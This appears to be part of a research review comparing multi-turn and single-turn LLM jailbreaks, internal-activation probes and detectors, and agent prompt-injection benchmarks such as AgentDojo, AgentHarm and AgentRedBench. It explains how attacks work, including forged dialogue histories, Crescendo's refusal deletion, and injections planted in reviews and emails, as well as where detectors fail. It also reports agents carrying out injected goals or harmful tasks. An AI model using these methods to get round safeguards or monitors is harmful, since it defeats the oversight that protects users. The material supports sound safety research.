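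Measurements of repeated attempts show how much it matters whether the attempts are independent. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of scripted multi-turn attacks and tests several older collections for comparison. One of these, CoSafe, had an ASR of 1.9% on GPT-4.1-mini with one try per script and Llama Guard as judge. Five independent tries would have raised that to 9.1%, but the measured figure was 3.6%. With another collection, RedQueen, tested on a small DeepSeek model with GPT-4o-mini as judge, five tries raised the ASR from 2.9% to 12.9%, close to the 13.7% expected from independent tries. If GPT-5.4's ASR rose in the same proportion as in the CoSafe test, five tries would bring it to only about 5%.

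The choice of five tries is uncertain. Conley and Chang calculate their multi-turn ASR as a share of attacks, not of conversations. They describe an attack as an interactive attempt over several turns, yet they count almost five attacks in the average conversation. If an "attack" in their data is one message, the fair comparison is with a single prompt, and retrying explains none of the gap. If it is a longer exchange, the right number of tries, $k$, is the number of messages in that exchange, which they do not give.

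Budgets also affect the multi-turn methods described earlier. X-Teaming reached 94.3% on GPT-4o when it had many plans to work through, but only 49.9% on GPT-4.1-mini when Song and colleagues allowed it one attempt per objective. The objectives, targets and judges also differed, so the smaller budget accounts for only some of the difference.

### Matching the objectives

Song and colleagues also compared the two formats on the same objectives, which removes one of the doubts about Cisco's study. To build their collection, they fine-tuned three language models to write whole conversations of two to six messages, without seeing any replies. They ran each conversation against several open-weight models and kept it if it succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge. A rewriting model revised conversations that worked on some models but not others. The final collection contained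 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 objectives.

The single-prompt attacks came from ADV-LLM, a separate system given the same objectives. The conversations had a higher attack success rate, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

That comparison favours the conversations, because they had already been shown to work and the single prompts had not. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-prompt scores exaggerates the gain further, since some of those scores will have been low by chance.

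A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of this selection. Song and colleagues had their attacker models write conversations for 50 new objectives from a dataset of single-turn red-team prompts. The table gives the ASR with one attempt.

| Target | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
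| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gap between single-prompt and multi-turn attacks is now 3 to 13 points, and longer conversations do not reliably widen it. This may still overstate the effect of adding turns, because a trained attacker wrote the conversations, while the single prompts came straight from the dataset. With only 50 objectives, a success rate of 8% means four successes, so it is hard to conclude much from the differences between the three models. None of the conversations adapted to the target model, so the remaining possible causes of the gap are accumulated context, intent split across turns, and better wording.

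### Retrying with and without memory

A test in which the target remembers nothing can show how much adaptation adds. Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 tasks for *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) in which a model handles material that an attacker partly controls. In one, the target decides whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. A program checks whether the target's output breaks the rules of the task, for instance by accepting that paper. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in a total of 945 runs.

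A run lasts up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the program's verdicts, but the target begins every round with an empty history. The paper's subtitle includes the term "multi-turn", but in this report's terms the benchmark is adaptive and single-turn, like PAIR.

On the first round, the attackers succeeded in 0% of runs against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of runs against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (These figures are from the full paper. An abstract that Jain and colleagues published through ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a range of 8.3–19.0% for the 15 rounds.) A gap like the one Cisco reported can therefore appear even when the target model never has a multi-turn conversation.

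These totals do not show whether attackers succeeded by adapting or by luck. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be 14%, close to the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the tasks. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 runs when they could see the earlier rounds, and in none of 36 when they could not but still had 15 attempts.

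In two of the 13 successes, the target approved computer code that the attacker had already repaired, which is arguably not a failure. Excluding these two, the result is still 11 successes against 0. The attacker in the control could not see its earlier attempts, so it may have written much the same message 15 times. The difference could therefore come partly from the multi-turn attacker varying its messages more, and not only from its learning what the target will accept. Testing another condition, in which the attacker saw its own messages but not the replies, would separate the two effects.

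The paper also tested giving the target a memory, again on three tasks, with Opus as the attacker. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when each round was a fresh conversation, but in only 17 of 54 when the target could remember the earlier rounds. Giving the attacker new instructions to use the continuing dialogue lowered the figure further, to 8 of 54.

Accumulated context protected the target in this experiment, plausibly because a target with a memory can detect repeated attempts to get round its instructions. Crescendo avoids this by deleting refusals from the conversation, so its success does not conflict with Jain and colleagues' result. A similar protective effect might explain the Nova models' low multi-turn scores, although Cisco's data cannot confirm it.

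### Putting the whole conversation into one prompt

Another way to isolate the effect of turns is to put all the attacker's messages from a conversation into a single prompt. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with 537 conversations from MHJ, a collection of successful attacks by professional red-teamers. Its method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), drops the target's replies and arranges the attacker's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short Python program. The prompt includes an instruction to answer every item in order. A judge scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counts as a success.

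| Target | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python program | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the single prompts always score higher than the conversations, by 3.6 to 17.5 points. But that column takes the best of three formats, so the single prompts get three tries for each one the conversations get. Individually, the formats score between 7.8 points below the original conversation and 14.3 points above it, and half of the 12 results are below it. On Llama-3-70B, all three formats scored lower than the conversation.

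The share of replies with the maximum harm score of 1 also fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, it dropped from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. The judge read only the last reply in each original conversation, but the reply to a folded prompt contains the answers to all the attacker's questions. If the harm was spread over several replies, the judge could see it in the folded version and miss it in the original.

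Even with these reservations, much of the attack still works in a single prompt. For these models, all from 2024, the attacker did not need to split the intent across separate messages or have the target's own replies in the history. There is also no sign in Cisco's figures that splitting is unusually effective. Its five families of multi-turn strategy, one of which breaks up information and reassembles it, had average success rates between 20.0% and 29.9%. But some tactics do depend on a real exchange. Ha and colleagues found that telling a model to carry on from its refusal tended to lose its effectiveness in a single prompt, which makes sense because there is no refusal to carry on from.

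M2S also doesn't account for the work of finding the attack. A human had to hold each conversation before anyone could combine its messages into one prompt, and probably adjusted the later messages to the model's replies. The experiment shows that a single prompt can reproduce much of what a tester found through conversation, but it doesn't show that the tester could have written that prompt without the conversation.

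An attacker can also forge the target's side of the conversation. Developers who call a model through an API can often send a list of messages labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, which the model treats as its conversation history. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker model to invent a dialogue in which the assistant has already been helping, and sends it in one call with the real request at the end. A judge scores the reply from 0 to 5. The attacker model then writes new dialogues based on the highest-scoring ones, for up to 100 attempts per objective.

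They then presented the same dialogue content in different ways to four open-weight models, using 50 objectives from HarmBench. A score of 4 means nearly complete harmful instructions, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

| What the target received | Average share scoring 4 or 5 | Average share scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The last request alone | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| The whole dialogue as one user message | 73.5% | 29.0% |
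| The dialogue with user and assistant labels | 97.5% | 90.0% |

Much of the effect comes from the wording. The last request alone worked on gpt-oss-120b 48% of the time, presumably because the search had already found a more acceptable wording. The same model had refused every plain HarmBench request. Flattening the whole dialogue into one message roughly doubled the average at the lower threshold. The labels made most of the difference to the worst replies, which rose from 29% to 90%.

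Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure itself makes the attacks work. Their search was biased toward that conclusion because it selected dialogues that worked in the labelled format. A search that used its 100 attempts on flattened messages might have found more effective ones. The number of attempts also mattered. On gpt-oss-120b, the share of objectives reaching a score of at least 4 rose from 40% after 10 attempts to 90% after 100.

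### What a better single-prompt suite could close

The part of the gap that comes from retrying is the easiest to close. A tester can send each prompt several times and report the share of objectives achieved at least once. This works only if the target's responses vary randomly, as they usually do in deployed models but not in HarmBench's targets. Where the same scripts keep failing, as with CoSafe, varying the wording between tries would help more than repeating them.

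A suite could also reuse findings from earlier conversations. Folded conversations test a richer $q$ with an empty history. Forged dialogues test a non-empty history, so they aren't strictly single-turn tests, but each needs only one call and the same ones can be given to every model. Together, the two methods could expose much of the weakness that comes from accumulated context and from questions split into parts. However, forged replies may contain things the target would never have written, so a success shows how the model responds to such a history but doesn't show that an attacker could produce that history in a real conversation.

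Adaptation is much harder to capture in a fixed list. Jain and colleagues resent the messages from 62 successful runs, each in a fresh conversation. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the model that had originally failed, but in only 12% against the other two models. The 40 forged dialogues that were most successful against gpt-oss-120b also transferred unevenly, scoring at least 4 in 70% of cases on GPT-5 but in only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7. A developer could run an adaptive single-turn attacker such as PAIR against each new model, which would recover some of the gap due to adaptation.

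Measuring the effect of the target's own replies requires a live conversation, and those replies can raise or lower its score. If retrying explains a gap like Claude Opus 4.5's, testers might find most of the failures behind it with a better single-prompt suite, but they could not have used one to predict that Nova 2 Lite would have the lowest multi-turn score in Cisco's study. The same question of what follow-up messages add applies to STING, which tests whether tool-using agents assist with illicit plans.

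An experiment that measured each cause separately would have to keep the objectives, judge and number of messages the same, and switch the attacker's memory and the target's memory on and off independently. Jain and colleagues come closest to this design, with 36 or 54 runs per condition on three tasks. Cisco's study is far larger, but it changes all of these factors at once.

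## Measurements inside the model during a multi-turn attack

Several research teams have studied how a model's internal processing changes as a conversation grows. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises at each layer before producing the next token. The Llama-3-8B models have 4,096 activations per token at each layer. These activations depend on all the text so far, so the same word produces different activations after different conversations.

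To interpret activations, researchers use a probe, which is a small classifier that takes them as input. They run the model on text they have labelled as harmful or benign, record the activations, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. For the simplest probes the rule is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations for a token, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted values, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The researchers can then run the model on a conversation and see on which side of the boundary each turn falls. The kettle shop, for instance, could train a probe on blunt demands for secret names and on ordinary customer questions. It could then check which group the chatbot's activations resemble when it fills in the table row for the Heron.

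Many studies summarise a probe or other detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Crescendo and the benign region

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Crescendo. The Microsoft team, which included two of Crescendo's inventors, compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that had extra training called circuit breakers. This training changes the activations on harmful content so that the model cannot continue normally and may produce gibberish.

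For each version, they trained a probe on the replies in 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single-turn exchanges. The probes classified held-out tokens with 99.7% and 99.9% accuracy. Those figures may be too high, because the team seems to have split the data by token, which would put parts of the same reply in both the training and test sets.

They then took the final harmful reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations, which they had conducted by hand. They fed that reply to the model after only the message that had prompted it, then after the last two turns, and so on until the whole conversation was included. Because the reply's wording never changed, any difference in its activations had to come from the conversation history.

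The share of the reply's tokens that the probe classified as harmful tended to fall as the history grew. It usually dropped sharply when the history went from one turn to two, except in a conversation about modifying a firearm. When the team replaced the whole history with a direct request for the harmful content, the share rose consistently. The team suggests that the model's activations stay in a "benign" region because each Crescendo message contains little that is openly harmful, and that by the last turn the model has all the context it needs to produce the forbidden content.

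Blocking the target's access to its own earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations, including one about making a drug, but had little effect in others. Putting the entire conversation, including those replies, into one user message barely changed the share, and four of the five conversations reformatted this way still worked as attacks on the circuit-breaker version.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, by contrast, found that user and assistant labels greatly changed how many replies received the maximum harm score. They used other models and chose dialogues that had worked with labels, so the two results may be compatible. Five conversations on one family of models are also too few to show whether labels matter in general.

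### Why circuit breakers did not carry over

The training for circuit breakers compares the activations of the model being trained with those of a frozen copy of the original. If $h$ and $h'$ are the two models' activations on the same harmful text, the training minimises

$$\max\bigl(0, \cos(h, h')\bigr),$$

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A second term keeps the activations on benign text close to the original. The defence therefore depends on harmful content producing activations similar to those in its training examples.

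According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the developers of circuit breakers had reduced the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers and 64.2% against the original model. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the same shift in activations, since a harmful reply that falls in the benign region may not trigger the defence.

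The averages hide large differences between requests. On a request for a Molotov cocktail manual, the ASR dropped from 55.6% to 7.1%, while on the firearm request it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. The team ran 20 attacks per objective, but 20 completed runs can't produce any of those four percentages, so some runs must be missing. They also found that the judge model's verdicts didn't always match their own definition of success, so they conducted the five conversations for the probe experiments by hand.

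Circuit breakers still seem to offer some protection over several turns. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that rewrites the target's replies to mislead the attacker's judge. Combining it with circuit breakers worked better than using either alone. X-Boundary, a related defence designed for multi-turn attacks, did better in tests by Song and colleagues, reducing the ASR of their scripted conversations on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. Defences that change activations can evidently work against multi-turn attacks, although these scripts could not adapt to the defence.

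### Whether the model still registers the harm

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) later reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They made 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals with each method, with up to ten turns per attempt. They used 100 harmless goals on matching topics for comparison.

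Instead of training a neural network, they subtracted the average activations for benign conversations from the average for harmful ones:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}.$$

The result is a direction, and activations that lie further along it count as more harmful. These activations came from the end of the attacker's message, before the target had replied. The direction was tested on 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another dataset.

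Harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as the attack progressed, particularly with Crescendo and ActorAttack. They were easiest to separate when the model received the whole conversation, and generally harder when it received only the latest message or the conversation flattened into one prompt. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

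They also computed a direction from successful and failed attacks, as a rough stand-in for refusal, and found it only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. This fits their summary of earlier single-prompt work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), in which activations at the end of the instruction reflected whether the request was harmful, while activations at the marker that closes the user's turn reflected whether the model would refuse. A model might therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

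The two multi-turn studies measured different things, so both could be right. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges and applied them to the target's reply. Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest separation from a direction computed on multi-turn conversations, which they applied to the attacker's message. In the kettle shop, a probe trained on earlier attempts to extract a name might detect the request for one more table row even if a probe trained on blunt demands for secret names did not.

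However, training on one kind of attack may not help much with another. The harmfulness directions for the three attack methods had only low to moderate similarity, and X-Teaming's direction was the least similar to the other two.

The direction also may not represent harmfulness at all. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later messages in an attack may be more explicit. A classifier that read only the text might also find those messages easier to identify, so the improvement over time need not mean that the model represents harmfulness. Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes may have picked up some other difference between Crescendo conversations and the single exchanges used in training.

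### Testing detectors on ordinary conversations

Many of the benign test goals in Husieva and Alvarez's study were simple questions, such as how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of benign conversations can make a detector look far better than it is.

They tested GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. It adds the word "Sure" after a prompt and computes a gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the likelihood of that answer. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. The detector therefore scores a prompt $x$ by

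$$S(x) = \cos\bigl(g(x), g_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr),$$

where $g(x)$ is the prompt's gradient and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for a set of known harmful prompts. To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. The detector never saw the target's replies.

With groups of three messages, the AUROC was 0.98 for separating 537 human-written attacks from 183 benign conversations generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell to 0.76 when the researchers replaced the generated conversations with 2,000 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The threshold that worked best on the generated data flagged 91% of the WildChat conversations as attacks. Some of the WildChat conversations did contain jailbreak templates, which the researchers kept as part of realistic traffic.

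The table gives the AUROC against the WildChat conversations for different amounts of history.

| Attacks and model | One message | Three messages | All user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

An AUROC of 0.31 means that the detector usually gave an ordinary conversation a higher danger score than a successful Crescendo attack. Crescendo was not designed to evade the detector, but its messages are polite and neutral, and the forbidden content appears mainly in the replies, which the detector could not read. The Crescendo sample may also overrepresent quick successes, because 51 of the 200 runs crashed when the attacker model's prompt grew too long, and the successful runs averaged about three turns.

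Sheta and colleagues say that results on Llama get worse with longer histories because harmless messages dilute the signal from a harmful one. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen, where using all the messages gave the best result, though still a poor one. In a small pilot, they also built the reference gradient from multi-turn attacks, but this did not help.

### Reading the whole conversation

A detector can also look for changes during a conversation. *NeuroFilter* (2026) does this by calculating "activation velocity", the change in the model's activations from one turn to the next. A steady drift might reveal an attack even if no single message does.

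Ozmen and Majumdar applied a related idea to the text of their 7,525 Crescendo attacks rather than to the target's activations. A separate encoder turned each message into a point, so that each conversation became a path. A classifier then used features such as the path's length and directness to predict whether the attack would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.991.

Almost all of this came from the number of turns. Failed attacks continued to the turn limit, while successful ones usually stopped much sooner. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With just the first two turns, it was 0.61.

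They estimate the contribution of length by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. The AUROC then corresponds to a separation $d$ between successes and failures:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The original result gives $d = 3.35$ and the best equal-length result gives $d = 0.74$. Length therefore accounts for $1-(0.74/3.35)^2$, or about 95%, of the squared separation.

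Requiring six turns also removed most of the successful attacks. The published percentages imply that about 640 of some 5,200 remained, so the equal-length result describes only the slowest eighth. The study also included no benign conversations, so it could not measure how often such a monitor would interrupt ordinary users. Even among attacks, about 70% of the monitor's predictions of success were wrong.

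Reported results are much better for detectors that read the conversation's words. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 14,038 conversations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.94, compared with about 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company. The results of Sheta and colleagues suggest that such a score could fall sharply on a different set of benign conversations.

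### Correlation, cause and larger models

If a model's activations look benign when it complies, the activations may have led it to comply, or both may result from something else in the conversation. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour follows. One technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. A second, steering, adds a multiple of a chosen direction:

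$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) uses steering to test whether harmfulness and refusal have separate causal roles. Husieva and Alvarez also cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who suppressed a model's refusals of a wide range of harmful requests by removing one direction from its activations. This is good evidence that some internal directions affect refusal, but it comes from single prompts.

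Neither of the two multi-turn studies made such a change and measured compliance. Husieva and Alvarez describe their results as correlational and recommend steering or patching as the next step. A direct test would be to take a successful Crescendo conversation, move the activations at the last turn towards the harmful region, and check whether the model now refuses. It would need a control that moves them equally far in a random direction, because any large change might disrupt the reply. Even a positive result would be limited because, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes, patching shows that an activation contributes to a behaviour in a particular set-up without fully explaining how the model works.

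The models in these two studies have between seven and nine billion parameters, and larger models might represent conversations differently. Outside researchers can't check this on closed models because they have no access to the activations, but the developers can. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model used as a classifier, with a small fraction of the compute, and the work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

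They also found that long inputs dilute the signal from a simple probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens. If 20 tokens each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a 100-token prompt but only 0.01 in a 10,000-token one. Taking the highest score instead gives 5 in both cases, and probes based on this idea handled long inputs better. However, Kramár and colleagues say that they have not fully solved the problem of multi-turn conversations, and that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

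## Simulated environments for testing tool-using agents

Researchers usually test tool-using agents in a simulated environment, which imitates an office, a bank or a travel service closely enough for the agent to work in it. Most of these environments have the same six parts. Suppose a travel company wants to test an agent that books hotels:

- The user's task is an ordinary request, such as booking the cheapest well-reviewed hotel in London for one night.
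- The tools are functions the agent can call to search for hotels, read reviews and make bookings.
- The stored data are the hotels, reviews and existing bookings, which the tools read and change.
- The place where an attacker can write is a field that a stranger could plausibly fill in, here the text of a hotel review.
- The attacker's goal is something the user never asked for, here a night at an expensive hotel in Paris.
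- The state check is a short program that inspects the booking records after the run.

In a test of direct misuse, a harmful request replaces the ordinary one, and the environment needs no field for a stranger's text.

The state check matters most when an agent's last message conflicts with what it did. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some agents frequently took a harmful action and then refused.

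### AgentDojo

The hotel example follows the design of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests indirect prompt injection in four environments. *AgentDojo* defines user tasks and attacker goals separately, then pairs every task with every goal in the same environment.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
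| Slack (team messaging, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each user task comes with two pieces of code, a check and a list of tool calls that would solve the task. The check compares the stored data before and after the run, and also covers the agent's answer if the user asked a question. The designers use the list to see which emails or reviews the agent has to open, so they can plant injections where the agent will read them. Each attacker goal has its own check.

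Even without an attack, the 2024 models each solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. Most solved 10 to 25 percentage points fewer when the environment contained an injection. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they attempted it.

The ASR also depended on the attack's wording, the environment and the attacker's goal. An injection that addressed both the user and the model by name had an ASR of 47.7% against GPT-4o, and getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. In the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return, the ASR was 92%. One travel goal counted as achieved only if the agent both booked the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailed the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the ASR was 0%.

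Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in its four environments, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of tasks and goals in it. Chen and colleagues call it static and say it simply appends malicious instructions to tool outputs. That seems too harsh, because AgentDojo's tools change the stored data, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes injections placed inside realistic content, such as the body of an email.

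### Scoring the task and the attack together

Suppose the hotel agent receives 20 booking tasks. Without an attack, it completes 16. With the planted review in place, it completes 12, and it makes the attacker's booking in 5 runs. Debenedetti and colleagues would report three figures:

$$\text{utility} = \tfrac{16}{20} = 80\%, \qquad \text{utility under attack} = \tfrac{12}{20} = 60\%, \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \tfrac{5}{20} = 25\%.$$

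A run counts towards utility under attack only if the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. If the agent books both the London hotel and the Paris one, the run counts only as a success for the attacker. The 12 runs and the 5 runs therefore cannot overlap. In the remaining 3, the agent failed the user without helping the attacker, which the ASR does not measure.

An agent that never calls a tool would make no bookings for the attacker, so its ASR would be 0%, the best possible score. The table compares this agent with three others.

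| Agent | Utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the example | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work when it sees a planted instruction | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores the planted instruction and carries on | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Ordinary utility can reveal that an agent does nothing, but it can't reveal that an agent stops working when it encounters an attack. Anyone could disable such an agent by posting a hotel review that contains an attack, and only the agent's utility under attack would show this weakness. Debenedetti and colleagues interpret utility under attack as a measure of resistance to denial of service, meaning attacks that aim to stop a system from working.

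Twenty runs are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 5 successes in 20 runs is about 11% to 47%, so an agent with an ASR of 35% on the same tasks might be no worse than one with 25%. AgentDojo's travel environment also has only 20 user tasks, but pairing them with seven attacker goals gives 140 cases. Cases that share a task are not fully independent, however.

### AgentHarm

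*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests direct misuse. It contains 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires two to eight different tools, and the agent usually has to use one tool's output in its next call. Every task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about the first tool to use, which makes 440 versions in all.

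The tools are fixed functions with no lasting effects. When the agent sends an email, for example, the tool returns a confirmation, but no mailbox changes. A state check would have nothing to inspect, so a hand-written rubric is used to grade the record of tool calls. In one task, the agent has to find a seller of forged documents and email an order. The rubric checks whether the agent called the search, web page and email tools, whether it called them in the right order, and whether it wrote to the address on the seller's page. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the right thing.

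A run that passes some of the checks earns partial credit, and Andriushchenko and colleagues call the average the harm score. It differs from an ASR because a score of 50% could mean that the agent finished half the tasks or that it half-finished all of them. The researchers report refusals separately, and look for them in every message because an agent sometimes refuses after using several tools.

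Some models of the time rarely refused the tasks. Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of them and had a harm score of 82.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, but adding a fixed jailbreak text to each request lowered its refusal rate to 16.7% and raised its harm score to 68.7%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote a harmless version of each task to test whether the jailbreak had made the agent less capable. The jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions. A much lower score on the harmful tasks would have meant that the agent agreed to help but did the job badly, so counting refusals alone would have exaggerated the danger.

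The user in AgentHarm sends only one message. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reuses AgentHarm's tools and rubrics with an attacker that pursues the task over several turns. Andriushchenko and colleagues also acknowledge that AgentHarm's rubrics can miss an unexpected but valid way of doing a task, and that its simple tools make the tasks easier and less realistic than the crimes they represent.

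### Running the tools or imitating them

Writing tools as software takes time, but a language model can imitate them instead. In ToolEmu, a 2023 test that both *AgentDojo* and *AgentHarm* discuss, a language model writes a plausible result whenever the agent calls a tool, and a language model also grades the run. Adding a tool takes little work because the designer only has to describe it. *AgentDojo* acknowledges that this approach scales better than its own.

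They object that it becomes unreliable when the test includes an injection. The planted review is meant to redirect any language model that reads it, so it might redirect a model imitating the booking system as well as the agent. It might also persuade the model that grades the run. The more effective the injection, the less the tester can trust the result. ToolEmu avoids this problem because it tests how agents handle vague instructions from well-meaning users, with no attacker involved.

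An imitated booking system may also have no booking records. If its only memory is the conversation, a hotel that the agent books in one call could be missing from the list it requests in the next, and testers have no reliable state to check. Ordinary software returns the same result for the same call and stored data, so testers can replay a run to find where it went wrong.

Tools built as real software can still behave unrealistically, though. AgentHarm's search tool returns a short fixed list if the query contains the expected word and otherwise reports that it found nothing. An agent that takes a sensible but unexpected route gets no further, whereas a language model simulating the tool could have improvised a result. Building an environment that is both repeatable and realistic takes a lot of work and money. Chen and colleagues report that their platform took 17 red-teaming specialists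 about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus \$120,000 in model fees.

Designers can also mix the two approaches by building the tools as software and using a language model as the judge.

### AgentRedBench

For *AgentRedBench* (2026), Dingeto and Leeney of StackOne, a company that sells software integrations, built mock versions of 24 business services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. A language model writes a new injection for every run, with up to five attempts per scenario, and the program places it in the mock service's data. The 215 scenarios exploit details that the user left open, rather than bluntly commanding the agent to ignore the user. In one example, the user asks the agent to acknowledge any urgent email, and the planted email supplies a different reply address.

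Across eight models, the attack success rate ranged from 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the user had set an explicit limit, such as allowing changes only to a record's description, attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on any model, but these cases have little weight in the benchmark.

The ASRs are high partly because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly worked. For this reason, they describe the ASRs as upper bounds and put more trust in the ranking of the models. The ASRs also include partial successes, a category that AgentDojo's all-or-nothing scoring lacks. Dingeto and Leeney define a joint score that requires the attack to fail and the user's task to succeed, but their main results for the eight models give only the ASR.

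Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both attacker and judge. GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the attempts again and agreed with Haiku on whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of them. In most of the disagreements, only GPT-5.4 found harm, so Haiku does not seem to have overcounted its successful attacks. But both judges read transcripts containing the planted text, and an injection that misled both would not show up as a disagreement.

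A state check alone could not replace this judge. In 92 of the 215 scenarios, the largest group, the attacker wants the agent to include a malicious link in its summary for the user. Doing so changes nothing in the mock services, so their records look normal after the run. A program could still search the reply for the link.

### The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

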